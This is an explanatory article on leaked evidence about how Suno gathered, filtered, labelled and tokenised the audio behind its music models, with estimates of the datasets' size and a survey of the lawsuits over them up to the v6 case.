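A proxy is a computer that passes on requests for someone else, so the website receives them from the proxy's IP address instead of the customer's. With 1,000 proxies each fetching one song a minute, the downloads would take about a day and a half instead of four years. Some proxies are in data centres, whose addresses websites can often recognise. Others, known as residential proxies, use home internet connections and look more like ordinary visitors. Proxies don't unscramble file addresses, so a company using them would still need a program such as YT-DLP.

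According to 404 Media, the leaked code suggested that Suno scraped songs from YouTube through proxies from Bright Data. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes Bright Data as an Israeli company that sells both kinds of proxy, as well as scraping tools and ready-made datasets. Bright Data was called Luminati Networks until 2021, according to Thunderbit's *Bright Data Review*.

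AI companies are an important market for Bright Data. In *The web data infrastructure built for AI labs*, it offers to find and extract video and audio "at web scale" and says that more than 70 percent of leading AI labs trust it. Gerencia quotes another of its advertisements, which promises "One API call. Any website. Zero blocks." These sales pages are recent, while the leaked code dates from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show which services Suno bought.

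The published details of the code don't show that either. They don't include the number of proxies, any dates or how many songs were downloaded through the proxies. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* says that Suno used Bright Data to get past YouTube's defences. That is the most likely purpose for a company downloading on this scale, but it is the outlet's interpretation. Proxies can also give access to videos that YouTube shows only in certain countries.

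Suno has neither admitted nor denied using Bright Data in the labels' first case. The labels' allegations about YouTube don't mention proxies, so Suno had no reason to address proxies in its answer. The labels probably left them out because they wrote the allegations before the leak. According to Music Business Worldwide, they asked to add the stream-ripping claim in September 2025, ten months before the leak, but didn't get Saylor's permission until 18 August 2026.

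Other rights holders sued soon after Bright Data's role became public. The music company Round Hill sued Suno and Bright Data on 17 August. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports Round Hill's claim that no outsiders knew of Bright Data's role until 404 Media published its story. Gerencia, a label and publisher of Regional Mexican music, sued both companies two weeks later, using the same lawyers as Round Hill.

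Gerencia's complaint, citing 404 Media, alleges that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube, Deezer and Genius. But 404 Media linked the proxies only to YouTube.

The complaint also alleges that the scraping required getting past logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by ‘Blurred Lines’ lawyer Richard Busch*. The published comments from the code don't describe any of this. The leaked files are the only evidence so far that Suno used Bright Data.

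Bright Data responded to both suits with the same statement, saying that it was reviewing the lawsuit and that it "provides access to publicly available information on the open internet". It did not say whether Suno had been a customer.

YouTube does not appear to have commented on the leak or on Suno's admissions, and it is not a party to the labels' case. It could clarify why it built the cipher.

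### How much of the music came from YouTube

In one paragraph of their complaint, the labels allege that Suno took "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in its training data from YouTube. The same paragraph calls the downloading illicit and describes stream ripping as a notorious form of piracy. Suno admitted getting audio from YouTube and denied the rest of the paragraph, so it may be disputing the quantity, the description or both. Its answer does not include the number of files it downloaded.

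The leaked code supports "many" better than "all". The two datasets named after YouTube Music account for more than two thirds of the listed hours. But Deezer offers much of the same commercial music, and if the audio in the "deezer" dataset came from Deezer, some of the labels' songs probably did too. The list may also be incomplete, because it seems far too short to cover the tens of millions of recordings that Suno says it used.

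The labels' audio fingerprinting can't show where a copy came from, because a song has nearly the same fingerprint whether it was taken from YouTube, Deezer or a CD. Download logs would be better evidence. File names might be too, because download programs often include a YouTube video's unique 11-character ID in the name of the saved file, but the complaint cites no list of such names.

A German case links stream ripping to particular songs, while Suno's answer in the American case names no song that it downloaded. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in Munich over works including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reports that the two sides agreed on much of the factual background, including that the works came from YouTube through stream ripping that bypassed the rolling cipher. The Munich court ruled against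 Suno on 31 July 2026, and in August the company was still considering an appeal.

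## How recordings were filtered, labelled and turned into training examples

Before downloaded recordings can be used for training, someone has to separate the music from everything else, find text that describes it, and convert the sound into tokens. The published parts of the leaked code show some of the sorting and labelling, and a German judgment describes the conversion.

### Filtering out non-music

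Suno's engineers planned to remove "non-music" from seven of the datasets, according to the comment that 404 Media quoted. Audio from YouTube needs such a filter because a music video may open with a minute of dialogue, and artists' channels carry interviews and tour announcements as well as songs. A model trained on the unfiltered files would learn to start some songs with speech.

A crude filter looks only at a file's title, length and category. A better one uses a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a clip is to be music. An engineer then picks the minimum score a clip needs to be kept. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the filter might remove a rap over a very faint beat that scores 40 percent and keep an advertisement with a jingle that scores 80 percent.

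The quoted comment doesn't include the method, the cut-off or the number of files Suno removed, so the hours listed for any of the seven datasets may include material that was never used to train a model.

In its main California disclosure, which seems to describe its newest models, Suno also says it removes "junk or other low-quality data", but it gives no further detail there. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes systems that keep poor recordings and train on clips labelled by quality. The model learns what a bad recording sounds like, and the developer can then steer it towards good ones. That would suit a collection full of amateur uploads, since some regional styles may exist online mainly in rough recordings.

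### Tags and lyrics

The name ytm_tagged doesn't make clear who wrote the tags. Uploaders add keywords to their videos, often to attract viewers. Few people write the kind of description a song generator needs, such as "slow bossa nova with brushed drums and a whispered female vocal". Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that music with good descriptions is scarce, so some developers have language models write the captions.

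A developer can also run a tagging model over the whole collection. *HeartMuLa* (2026) presents a family of open music models, including one that matches recordings with words for tagging and search. Automatic tags take little effort to produce, but the song generator learns their mistakes. If the tagger labels every song with an accordion as French, users who ask for French rap may get rap with an accordion in it.

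In its main disclosure, Suno lists "metadata transcriptions from large language models" as a data source. The phrase could mean descriptions of the music, transcribed lyrics or both. The other listed sources are mainly users' content and licensed music, so the entry doesn't show who or what tagged the YouTube recordings in 2023 or 2024.

Lyrics give a model more specific information than tags do, but a page of lyrics usually has no timing. A three-minute song might have 300 words, and the model has to learn from many examples when each word is sung. The lyrics also have to match the particular recording, since a live version may repeat the chorus and a radio edit may cut a verse. Training on enough mismatched pairs could teach a model to skip some of the user's lyrics or add extra lines.

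One remedy is to transcribe the singing automatically, compare the result with the written lyrics and discard the pairs that disagree too much. The *HeartMuLa* family includes a lyric recogniser that could do the transcription.

### A cappella versions

According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media inferred that Suno was trying to isolate vocals when its code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs.

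On YouTube, "a cappella" can mean a choir's arrangement of a pop song or the original singer's track with the instruments removed. The singer's track is more useful for training because drums and guitars cover much of the vocal detail in a finished record, such as the breath before a line or the end of a consonant.

A bare vocal is also useful when paired with the full recording of the same performance. With enough such pairs, a model can learn to split a finished song into voice and instruments, which engineers call stem separation. Suno's main disclosure lists stem separation among the uses of its data. A model can also learn to add instruments to a voice. *HAFM* (2026) describes a system that generates an accompaniment from an isolated vocal.

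The reports don't give the number of a cappella versions that Suno found, or show that it downloaded any. None of the nine named datasets is obviously a collection of them, although youtube_music could include some.

### Podcasts

The largest collection effort in the published material was for speech. According to Music Business Worldwide, the code used PodcastIndex, a public directory, to compile some 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes each. Suno then tried to download about a million hours of audio. The minimum requirement accounts for that target almost exactly:

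420,000 podcasts × 5 episodes × 0.5 hours = 1,050,000 hours

Many podcasts have hundreds of episodes, so downloading every episode would have produced far more audio. Suno probably planned to take about five episodes from each podcast, which would give it many different voices without too much of any one.

The files show that Suno tried to download podcasts, but not that it finished. Podcasts are missing from both the list of datasets with their hours and the list of datasets for the program with the non-music filter. Suno may have abandoned the download, stored the results elsewhere, or started after its engineers wrote those lists.

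The podcast target was nearly seven times the length of ytm_tagged, the largest music dataset. Podcasts could help a music model learn pronunciation, including in the many languages that commercial music covers thinly. Singers and speakers use the same consonants, rap is close to speech, and podcasts usually have no drums covering the words. But podcasts can't teach a model to hold a note or slide between pitches, so Suno would still have needed sung recordings.

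There is some evidence that Suno used speech this way. According to *Making Transformers Sing*, Summify's summary of Shulman's interview with the podcast Latent Space, Suno trained on audio other than music to make its vocals more realistic. Software wrote the summary, so Shulman may have put it differently.

The podcasts could also have been for Suno's separate speech models. In its disclosure for those models, Suno says it trained on "millions of public audio files" and gives two different start dates for collecting them, autumn 2022 and spring 2023. Five episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts would make 2.1 million files, which fits the disclosure, but so would many other collections.

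Some of the audio may also have been used to train the filter, since a classifier needs examples of non-music. That would take far less than a million hours.

### How Suno joined text to audio

Munich Regional Court I (2026) described the next stage in its judgment of 31 July, in which it held that Suno had infringed songwriters' rights. German judgments set out undisputed facts before each side's claims, and the description appears there. The court therefore didn't have to weigh evidence on these points, but Suno could have contested them and apparently did not.

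According to the court, Suno collected metadata for the disputed songs, such as title, genre and lyrics, from websites that made it freely available. It then linked the metadata to the audio it had taken from YouTube, forming "bundles". A bundle for "Daddy Cool" might have contained the recording, the title, the word "disco" and the lyrics.

This supports the idea that a dataset such as genius_hq could combine text from one site with audio from another, although the judgment does not name the sites that supplied the metadata.

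Suno also converted and formatted the songs, extracted features from them and made spectrograms, which are charts of the frequencies in a sound over time. It used the songs to build training, validation and test sets. Developers normally keep validation and test recordings out of training to check whether a model has learned general patterns or only the songs it trained on. Suno kept backups too, so several copies of a song could exist before training began.

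The court adds that the training data included millions of complete recordings, because excerpts can't show how a song's structure develops over several minutes. If Suno used the Deezer dataset for the same models, that dataset is therefore somewhat less likely to have consisted of 30-second previews.

In the American case, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment allege a similar process. They allege in their complaint that Suno copies recordings and their metadata, cleans them and converts them to standard formats, makes further copies while encoding them, and feeds the results to its models. The labels use "cleaning" to mean removing anything Suno doesn't want, so it would include the non-music filter. They also allege that only part of what Suno collected became training material.

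The labels say that Suno, like other makers of audio generators, "generally" follows these steps, so some of their description may come from common practice and not from Suno's documents. Their description matches the Munich account on the main points but has no separate step for linking text to audio. The Munich account, in turn, omits the filter for non-music that appears in the leaked code.

### Artists' names

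The court's examples of metadata don't include the artist's name, which fits the spokesperson's statement that Suno keeps names out of its metadata categories. Shulman (2026) went slightly further on 6 August in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, writing that the company "intentionally chose not to use artist names in our training metadata".

The spokesperson's narrower wording, which Music Business Worldwide also reports, could be true even if names remained in other categories. YouTube titles often begin with the artist's name, for example, and some rappers say their own names in their lyrics. The comments quoted from the leaked code don't show which fields Suno kept or whether it removed names from them.

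Names can also appear in the audio itself. Many hip-hop producers open their tracks with a short spoken signature called a producer tag, which stays in the recording even if the metadata is changed or removed. According to the German text of the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), Suno says it restricts the use of producer tags, artist names and lyrics in prompts.

Leaving out names should make it harder for a model to connect a singer's voice with a name a user types, but the model can still connect the voice with a description. If only a few recordings in the training data share the same decade, genre and type of voice, a description of all three may work almost as well as a name.

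Shulman also wrote that Suno has "never allowed prompts for specific artists" and replaces a name in a prompt with a description of the music. But the labels' complaint quotes prompts that include "bill haley comets" and "jerry lee lewis", and Suno generated songs from them. Both accounts can be true if Suno accepted the prompts but removed the names before the model received them. The labels also entered the original lyrics, so the results don't show that the names had any effect.

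### How a codec turns sound into tokens

A digital recording is a long list of measurements of a sound wave. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman describes working from this list without building in any music theory. He says a model with the twelve notes of Western music built in would never produce any others. The recordings he describes have 48,000 measurements a second, so a three-minute song has 8.64 million for each audio channel, too many to predict one at a time.

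An audio codec shortens the list. Its encoder turns sound into tokens, and its decoder turns tokens back into sound. Developers train the two together so that the decoder's output resembles the original recording as closely as possible.

Modrzejewski and colleagues use MusicGen, a music generator that Meta released in 2023, as an example. Its codec takes sound at 32,000 measurements a second and cuts it into frames of 640, which makes 50 frames a second. Each frame becomes four tokens, and each token is a row number in a table of 2,048 rows. Each token after the first corrects the error that the earlier ones left.

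Suppose the encoder has reduced a frame to the number 7.3. Real encoders produce many numbers for each frame, but they follow the same procedure. The first table contains 0, 4, 8 and 12. The closest entry is 8, the third in the table, so the first token is 3. Subtracting 8 from 7.3 leaves -0.7. The second table contains -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the closest entry is -0.5, so the second token is 2. The decoder looks up both tokens, adds 8 and -0.5, and gets 7.5.

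At 50 frames a second and four tokens a frame, each second of audio becomes 200 tokens, and a three-minute song becomes 36,000. The tokens take up 2,200 bits a second, about 1/230 of the space the same sound would take uncompressed at 16 bits per measurement.

The saving comes with some loss of detail, because the decoder in the example can't recover the last 0.2. In its defence in LG München I, Suno argues that because tokenising loses information, no one could exactly reconstruct any part of a recording from the tokens. That is right about exact copies, but the tokens can still preserve a recognisable song, because 7.5 is close to 7.3 and developers design codecs so that listeners notice as little difference as possible.

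Munich Regional Court I puts the length of the slices at about 10 to 50 milliseconds, depending on the method and the quality required. MusicGen's 20-millisecond frames fall in that range, as do those of many other codecs, so the judgment doesn't reveal which setting Suno chose.

### How a model learns to use lyrics and tags

During training, the model receives the text from a bundle and predicts the song's tokens in order. For each prediction, the program calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The total for a song is:

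L = -Σ ln p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, c)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the tokens before it are the song so far, and c is the text, including the lyrics and tags. The program adjusts the model to make L smaller.

When a singer is about to sing the word "rain", the next word could be almost anything if the model uses only the sound so far. The model might then give the correct token a probability of 2 percent, for a penalty of 3.9. If it also uses the lyrics, where "rain" comes next, it might give the token 20 percent, and the penalty drops to 1.6.

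Across millions of songs, the adjustments therefore favour a model that follows the lyrics, without anyone writing a rule that connects letters with sounds. Tags lower the penalty in the same way, but over longer stretches of music. In a song tagged "disco", the model can predict a bass drum on every beat before the first one occurs.

### From Bark to recent song generators

Suno has published the design of one model in detail, its 2023 speech model Bark. Suno's *Model Card* describes it as a series of three transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots use. The first turns text into semantic tokens, which represent roughly what the voice says and when. The second uses these to produce a coarse version of the sound, made up of the first two tokens for each frame in EnCodec, Meta's audio codec. The third fills in the finer tokens, for a total of eight per frame.

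This arrangement lets the model determine the words and timing in a short sequence of semantic tokens before it generates the details of the voice. *Bark*, a page in the manual for the open speech library TTS, gives a rate of 49.9 semantic tokens per second. EnCodec uses 75 frames per second with eight tokens each, which makes 600 tokens per second, about twelve times as many.

Many earlier speech programs first converted text into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, but Bark skips this step. According to OpenVINO's tutorial on running the model, this lets Bark handle other things in its training data, such as song lyrics and sound effects. That made the step from speech to singing shorter. Latent Space's interview *Making Transformers Sing* has a chapter called "Suno's TTS origins with Bark and Parakeet", where TTS stands for text to speech.

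The later music models have a different design. In a case about versions 3.5 and 4, Munich Regional Court I found that Suno's system contained both a transformer and a diffusion model, which starts from noise. The judgment doesn't describe how the two parts work together.

Published song generators offer a likely answer. In several recent systems, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, a language model plans the song in outline and a diffusion model, or a closely related type, produces the finished sound. Qwen-Music, from 2026, uses 25 tokens a second for the outline, or 4,500 for a three-minute song. Its developers trained the tokens to preserve lyrics and pitch, and left most of the remaining detail to the second model. Shorter token sequences make long songs easier to generate. The main model in *HeartMuLa* can produce up to six minutes of music from lyrics, a style description and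 a reference recording.

Other developers give the voice and the accompaniment separate tokens, so the model can follow the lyrics without picking the singer out of the mix. Isolated vocals would be useful for training such a system, but nothing published from the leaked code shows that Suno built one.

Suno has not disclosed its token rate, the tags it trained with, or how many of its recordings had lyrics. When Suno released its v6 models in September 2026, Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* reported that the company declined to explain how they work and said only that it had trained them on a new set of data.

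## How much audio the datasets held

The nine figures in the leaked code add up to 381,813 hours, or about 43.6 years of continuous sound. The two YouTube datasets make up about 70 percent of the total, and Pond5 another 16 percent. Deezer, which appeared in many of the headlines, accounts for about 3 percent.

### Possible double counting

Adding the figures assumes that no recording is in more than one dataset. That assumption is weakest for youtube_music and ytm_tagged, because both names point to YouTube Music. If youtube_music lay wholly inside ytm_tagged, the sum would count its 113,879 hours twice, and the true total would be:

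381,813 − 113,879 = 267,934 hours

If the two datasets shared as many songs as possible, they would hold 267,934 hours of audio in total, or 30.6 years. YouTube's share would drop to 57 percent, still far more than any other source's. If the datasets shared fewer songs, the total would fall between 267,934 and 381,813 hours.

Popular songs could be in the Deezer and Genius datasets as well. In the extreme case, where every recording in youtube_music, deezer and genius_hq was also in ytm_tagged, 238,032 hours of different recordings would remain. A search for identical files would have missed most of these duplicates, because YouTube and Deezer compress their audio separately and their files for the same recording differ. Finding those copies takes audio fingerprinting or comparing titles and artists.

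### The average length of a clip

YouTube_music is the only dataset with both a published number of hours and a published number of clips. Dividing one by the other gives an average length:

113,879 hours × 3,600 ÷ 2,013,545 clips ≈ 204 seconds

The average clip lasts 3 minutes 24 seconds, as long as an ordinary pop song. Other large collections of whole songs have slightly higher averages. The German nonprofit LAION compiled a list of 12,320,916 YouTube tracks that would take 91 years to play, according to Schmahl (2026), in *AI Training Data 2026*. That is about 3 minutes 53 seconds per track. *Shao* (2026), a paper on a song generator of that name, describes about 18 million tracks lasting roughly 1.2 million hours in total, or about 4 minutes each.

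But the hours and the clip count come from different files, which Suno's engineers may have written months apart. The average clip would be 137 seconds long if the dataset had grown to three million clips by the time someone noted the hours, or 273 seconds if it held only 1.5 million then.

In either case, the dataset probably still consisted mostly of whole songs, even if the average wasn't exactly 204 seconds. If the clips were 30-second excerpts, there would have to be 13.7 million of them, nearly seven times the recorded number. The dataset could still have included some very short and very long files. For example, a one-hour concert and twenty 30-second clips have an average length of 200 seconds.

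### How many tracks

At 204 seconds per track, 381,813 hours is about 6.7 million tracks. The 61,026 recordings that Universal and Sony say they identified would be about 0.9 percent of that total.

A single average length doesn't suit every dataset. Symphony movements from IMSLP can last 15 minutes, while many Freesound clips last a few seconds. These two datasets are too small to change the total much, but the lengths assumed for Deezer and Pond5 affect it more.

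If the Deezer audio consisted of 30-second previews, Suno copied parts of about 1.47 million songs rather than 217,000 full songs.

Pond5 says it has 2.5 million music tracks. If the tracks in Suno's 62,117 hours of Pond5 audio averaged 204 seconds, Suno would have had about 1.1 million of them, or 44 percent. Stock music is often shorter than a pop song because customers use it in advertisements and short videos. At an average of two minutes, the hours would cover 1.86 million tracks, or 75 percent of the library, and at 89 seconds they would cover all of it.

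Pond5's catalogue may also have been smaller in 2023 or 2024, which would make Suno's share larger. All of these estimates fit 404 Media's conclusion that Suno took a substantial portion of the library.

The next table shows how the estimated number of tracks changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Hours | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| youtube_music inside ytm_tagged; 240 seconds per track | 267,934 | 4.0 million |
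| youtube_music inside ytm_tagged; 204 seconds per track | 267,934 | 4.7 million |
| No overlap; 204 seconds per track | 381,813 | 6.75 million |
| No overlap; 30-second Deezer previews, two-minute Pond5 tracks, 204 seconds for the rest | 381,813 | 8.8 million |

### Suno's "tens of millions" of recordings

All four estimates are well below the "tens of millions of recordings" that Suno described to the court in August 2024. Even 20 million tracks at 204 seconds each would last 1.13 million hours, three times the total in the leaked code.

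One likely reason is that the file doesn't list everything. The nine names don't include SoundCloud, Bandcamp or the Internet Archive, where visitors can play a lot of music without an account. A company that had collected "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" from the open internet would presumably have used sites like these.

Suno may also have kept downloading after its engineers wrote the comments. Some of the comments may be from 2024, which would leave little time before the court filing, but with 1,000 proxies each fetching one song a minute, Suno could have downloaded another 13 million songs in about nine days. LAION's list shows that YouTube alone had enough music.

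The podcasts Suno tried to download would explain much less. Adding about 2.1 million episodes would nearly quadruple the hours of audio but raise the number of files only from 6.75 million to just under nine million. Suno's 2024 statement was also about music files, not speech.

Another possibility is that Suno counted excerpts of songs. Developers often cut recordings into short pieces for training. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), the first two stages of training for that model's tokenizer used 30-second excerpts, and the later stages used full songs of up to five minutes. Cutting 381,813 hours into 30-second excerpts would produce about 46 million, which would fit "tens of millions".

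A collection of short clips can look much larger by item count than by playing time. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), a paper on a large audio collection, lists 1,809,152 items from Jamendo totaling 14,654.9 hours, or about 29 seconds each. Jamendo says only that it has more than 500,000 tracks, so many of the items are probably different parts of the same tracks.

Suno's wording in court is partly consistent with this explanation. In its September 2026 answer, Suno repeatedly refers to "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings", and two excerpts from one song could be two instances. But another paragraph refers to "tens of millions of sound recordings", which is hard to read as a count of excerpts. The 2024 filing, as quoted by 404 Media, also refers to recordings.

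In another paragraph of the 2026 answer, Suno admits only to "millions of different kinds of sound recordings". This single use of "millions" is probably loose drafting, because Suno uses the larger number so often. Taken literally, it would match the leaked figures without further explanation, as would the Munich court's description of millions of complete recordings.

The simplest explanation for the gap is missing sources, later downloads, or both. A dated list of the files Suno used for training would show whether that is right.

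In its current California disclosure, Suno reports over 100 million music files and says that the volume of available data is consistent with the number of outputs its users have generated. The count therefore probably includes many songs that Suno's own models made, so it doesn't show how many recordings the company had scraped by 2024.

### Other music models

The listed hours would put Suno's collection in the middle of the range for recent song generators. The closest match is the open model described in *YuE2* (September 2026), which was trained on 346,000 hours. Its developers used mainly synthetic music, most of it licensed from the company Tokenwave.AI, and recordings released under CC0, a notice by which creators give up their rights as far as the law allows.

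A developer can therefore now assemble about as much audio as the leaked code lists, without scraping a streaming service. Suno could hardly have done this in 2023, when few generators could produce a usable song. Synthetic music may also depend indirectly on commercial recordings, if the generator that made it was trained on them.

Several other recent models used more audio. *LeVo 2* (2026) reports about 500,000 hours of songs in total. *Shao* describes a model whose tokenizer was trained on 1.2 million hours from an internal collection at the Central Conservatory of Music. Modrzejewski and colleagues put Qwen-Music's training data at more than five million hours, the most of any song generator they list.

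A total as large as Qwen-Music's may include audio other than music. The *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (2026), on an audio compressor from the same family of models, also gives a total of five million hours, but only about 1.3 million of those are music, and most of the rest are speech.

Among the older models, *YuE* (2025), the predecessor of YuE2, used 650,000 hours of music from the internet. *The Artist is Present* (2025) puts MusicGen's training data at about 20,000 hours.

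| Model | Published | Hours of audio | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2 | September 2026 | 346,000 | *YuE2* |
| Qwen-Music | July 2026 | more than 5 million | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| LeVo 2 | June 2026 | about 500,000 | *LeVo 2* |
| Shao | May 2026 | about 1.2 million | *Shao* |
| HeartMuLa | 2026 | 100,000 | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| DiffRhythm+ | 2025 | 120,000 | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
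| YuE | March 2025 | 650,000 | *YuE* |
| MusicGen | 2023 | about 20,000 | *The Artist is Present* |

Most of these figures describe audio that developers used for training, while the leaked code lists audio that Suno had collected. DiffRhythm+, for example, was trained on 120,000 of the 300,000 hours its developers collected. If Suno had discarded the same proportion, about 153,000 hours would have remained. Developers may also use only a small part of their data at some stages of training. For one later stage, the LeVo 2 team kept only the top 0.5 percent of songs in each category, ranked by automated ratings of musical quality.

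More training audio doesn't necessarily produce better songs. In a January 2025 blind listening test by YuE's developers, 40 researchers compared songs from several generators and preferred Suno's version 4 to YuE, even though YuE was trained on far more music than the leaked code listed. Only 10 percent of YuE's music had matching lyrics after filtering, and its developers attributed the weaker sound quality to their method of converting audio into tokens. Suno may also have trained version 4 on much more audio than the nine datasets contain.

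The collection was very large by the standards of 2023. It held about 19 times as much audio as MusicGen's training data, or 13 times as much if ytm_tagged already included youtube_music. *The Artist is Present*, published before the leak, inferred that the commercial systems had trained on much more data than MusicGen, but it had only press reports and the variety of music those systems produced to go on.

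Collections of tens of millions of recordings existed before Suno launched. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, MuLan, a 2022 model that matches music with written descriptions, was trained on 44 million recordings.

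## Which Suno models the data fed

None of the leaked code that 404 Media quoted links a dataset to a named Suno model. One comment lists seven datasets that a program would use, but doesn't show whether the program was preparing data for v3, v4 or an unreleased experiment. The connection has to be inferred from release dates, court records and what Suno has said about its newer models.

### Release dates and the age of the code

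Suno confirmed the dates of its early releases in its September 2026 answer to the labels. It launched a beta version of its music generator in July 2023, at first through the chat service Discord, and announced in December that Microsoft would build it into the Copilot chatbot. It released v3 on 21 March 2024, v3.5 on 30 May and v4 on 19 November. Version 4.5 followed in May 2025 and v5 that September.

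The leaked code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, the same two years in which Suno released every version up to v4. The quoted comments are undated. If an engineer noted the hours of audio in the nine datasets in December 2023, Suno could have used all of that audio for v3. If the note is from September 2024, some of the audio may have arrived too late for v3 and v3.5.

The data's link to the beta is the least certain, because Suno must have trained that model by the middle of 2023 and may have collected only a small part of the audio by then.

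Versions 3 and 3.5 came out ten weeks apart, and Suno admits that it described v3.5 as an updated version of v3. Suno probably didn't replace its training data in that time, so evidence about one version is also evidence about the other. The main difference was the maximum song length, which was two minutes in v3 and four minutes in v3.5. The average clip in youtube_music was about 3 minutes 24 seconds, so many of its tracks would have fitted whole within v3.5's limit. Suno could have cut the same tracks into shorter pieces for v3.

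Suno had announced by the spring of 2024 that it was developing v4, so its engineers were working on v4 during the period the leaked code appears to cover.

The table gives an estimate for each version.

| Model | Release | Trained on the leaked datasets? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | July 2023 | Possibly, on part of them | Suno may have collected most of the audio later |
| v3 | 21 March 2024 | Likely | Close in time and design to v3.5 |
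| v3.5 | 30 May 2024 | Very likely | Undisputed facts in the Munich case |
| v4 | 19 November 2024 | Very likely | Undisputed facts in the Munich case |
| v4.5 | May 2025 | Likely | No sign that Suno had replaced its data |
| v5 | September 2025 | Likely | No sign that Suno had replaced its data |
| v6 | 9 September 2026 | Probably not directly | Suno says it used a new set of data |

### What the Munich case adds

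GEMA's case in Munich concerned songs that v3.5 and v4 had generated. Suno didn't dispute there that it had taken the original songs from YouTube and trained on them. The evidence that those two versions were trained on songs from YouTube therefore doesn't depend on the hacker's files.

The judgment doesn't name any datasets, so "Daddy Cool" could have been in youtube_music, ytm_tagged or a YouTube collection that the quoted comments don't mention. But Suno was building the two known collections in the same period, and it would be odd if it had trained v3.5 and v4 on YouTube audio without using its largest collections of that audio.

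The case is much weaker evidence about the other platforms. The comment listing seven datasets includes Deezer, Genius and Jamendo alongside the two YouTube collections, so Suno at least planned to use them in the same program. Pond5 isn't on that list, so its link to v3.5 and v4 is even weaker.

### The models on sale when the code leaked

The best evidence about v4.5 and v5 comes from an interview about v6. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG* (2026), Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 on data "different from the data that the previous models were trained on". The new set, for example, "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". This implies that Suno trained its earlier models on the two companies' recordings, and Brody makes no exception for v5.

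Suno also had little to replace the old data with. All three major record companies were suing it when it released v5, and it signed its first licence with one of them two months later. It could still have dropped individual datasets, such as Jamendo's, without anyone outside the company noticing.

Suno said in July that the stolen source code was "no longer in use". Every model it offered at the time predated v6, which came out eight weeks after the leak. Even if the code was obsolete, customers were probably still making songs with models trained on the audio it had collected.

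A trained model doesn't need its training recordings to generate music. What it learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and deleting the audio files doesn't change them. The surest way to remove the influence of a set of recordings is to train a new model without them, which Suno says it did for v6.

### The Warner settlement and v6

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and granted it a licence. Warner's companies left the lawsuit in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the settlement committed Suno to launching more advanced licensed models and retiring its existing ones. Most of the other terms are confidential.

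Suno took about ten months to deliver. On 9 September 2026 it released v6 and the less predictable v6-wild for paying subscribers, along with v6-mini, a faster version that anyone can use. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch, from the ground up". Developers normally use "from scratch" to mean that training began with random parameters rather than an older model's. The phrase doesn't indicate which songs v6 learned from.

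Brody said v6 was built from licensed music, user data, and what the team had learned about users' preferences and about building models. Warner chose which recordings to hand over. Suno hasn't published the number of recordings or the catalogues they came from. Constantin calls this a significant gap in a launch built around licensing.

BMG and the distributor Believe are also partners, but their music probably played little or no part in the version of v6 released in September. BMG signed its deal on 12 August, four weeks before the launch, and Believe's was announced the day before. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and was only then adding music from BMG and participating Believe artists. Constantin's headline, which describes the models as trained on BMG's catalogue, is therefore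 premature. If Suno adds the music, v6 will change after its release, and a description of its training data written in September may be out of date a few months later.

According to Music Business Worldwide, BMG says its deal with Suno also settles Suno's earlier use of its works, although BMG had not joined the 2024 lawsuit. That suggests BMG believed its music was in the older training data, but the company didn't say which models had used it.

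Suno calls v6 its best model, although it trained v6 without the recordings of two of the three largest record companies. When Music Business Worldwide asked how, Brody answered that many of the improvements come from research, model design and tuning the models to users' preferences. This is plausible, since listeners preferred Suno's v4 to YuE, an open model trained on far more music than the leaked code lists. But a new model can also improve by learning from an older one, and the labels say v6 did.

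### Whether Suno has withdrawn the older models

Suno promised on 10 August that "all prior models will be retired" once the new generation launched. Brody said this would happen on launch day. Shulman (2026) wrote less precisely in *Introducing v6* that Suno would retire the older models "as v6 rolls out".

These were all statements about the future, and neither Suno nor the press appears to have confirmed since then that the withdrawal is complete. The announcements also don't mention Microsoft's Copilot, which gave people access to Suno's music outside Suno's website.

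Retiring a model normally means customers can no longer use it. The company may keep a copy for research, comparison with newer models or as evidence in a lawsuit. Suno did not promise in these announcements to delete the older models or the recordings used to train them. The songs customers made with the older models still exist, and the dispute over v6 is largely about what Suno did with those songs.

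### The labels' case against v6

Universal and Sony sued over v6 on 18 September, nine days after its release. In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) describes the alleged practice as a "roundabout way" of training on unlicensed music.

According to the labels, Suno copied their recordings to train its older models, then trained v6 on songs those models generated, so the value of the recordings passed into v6 (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" and argue that training on an infringing model's output only disguises the infringement.

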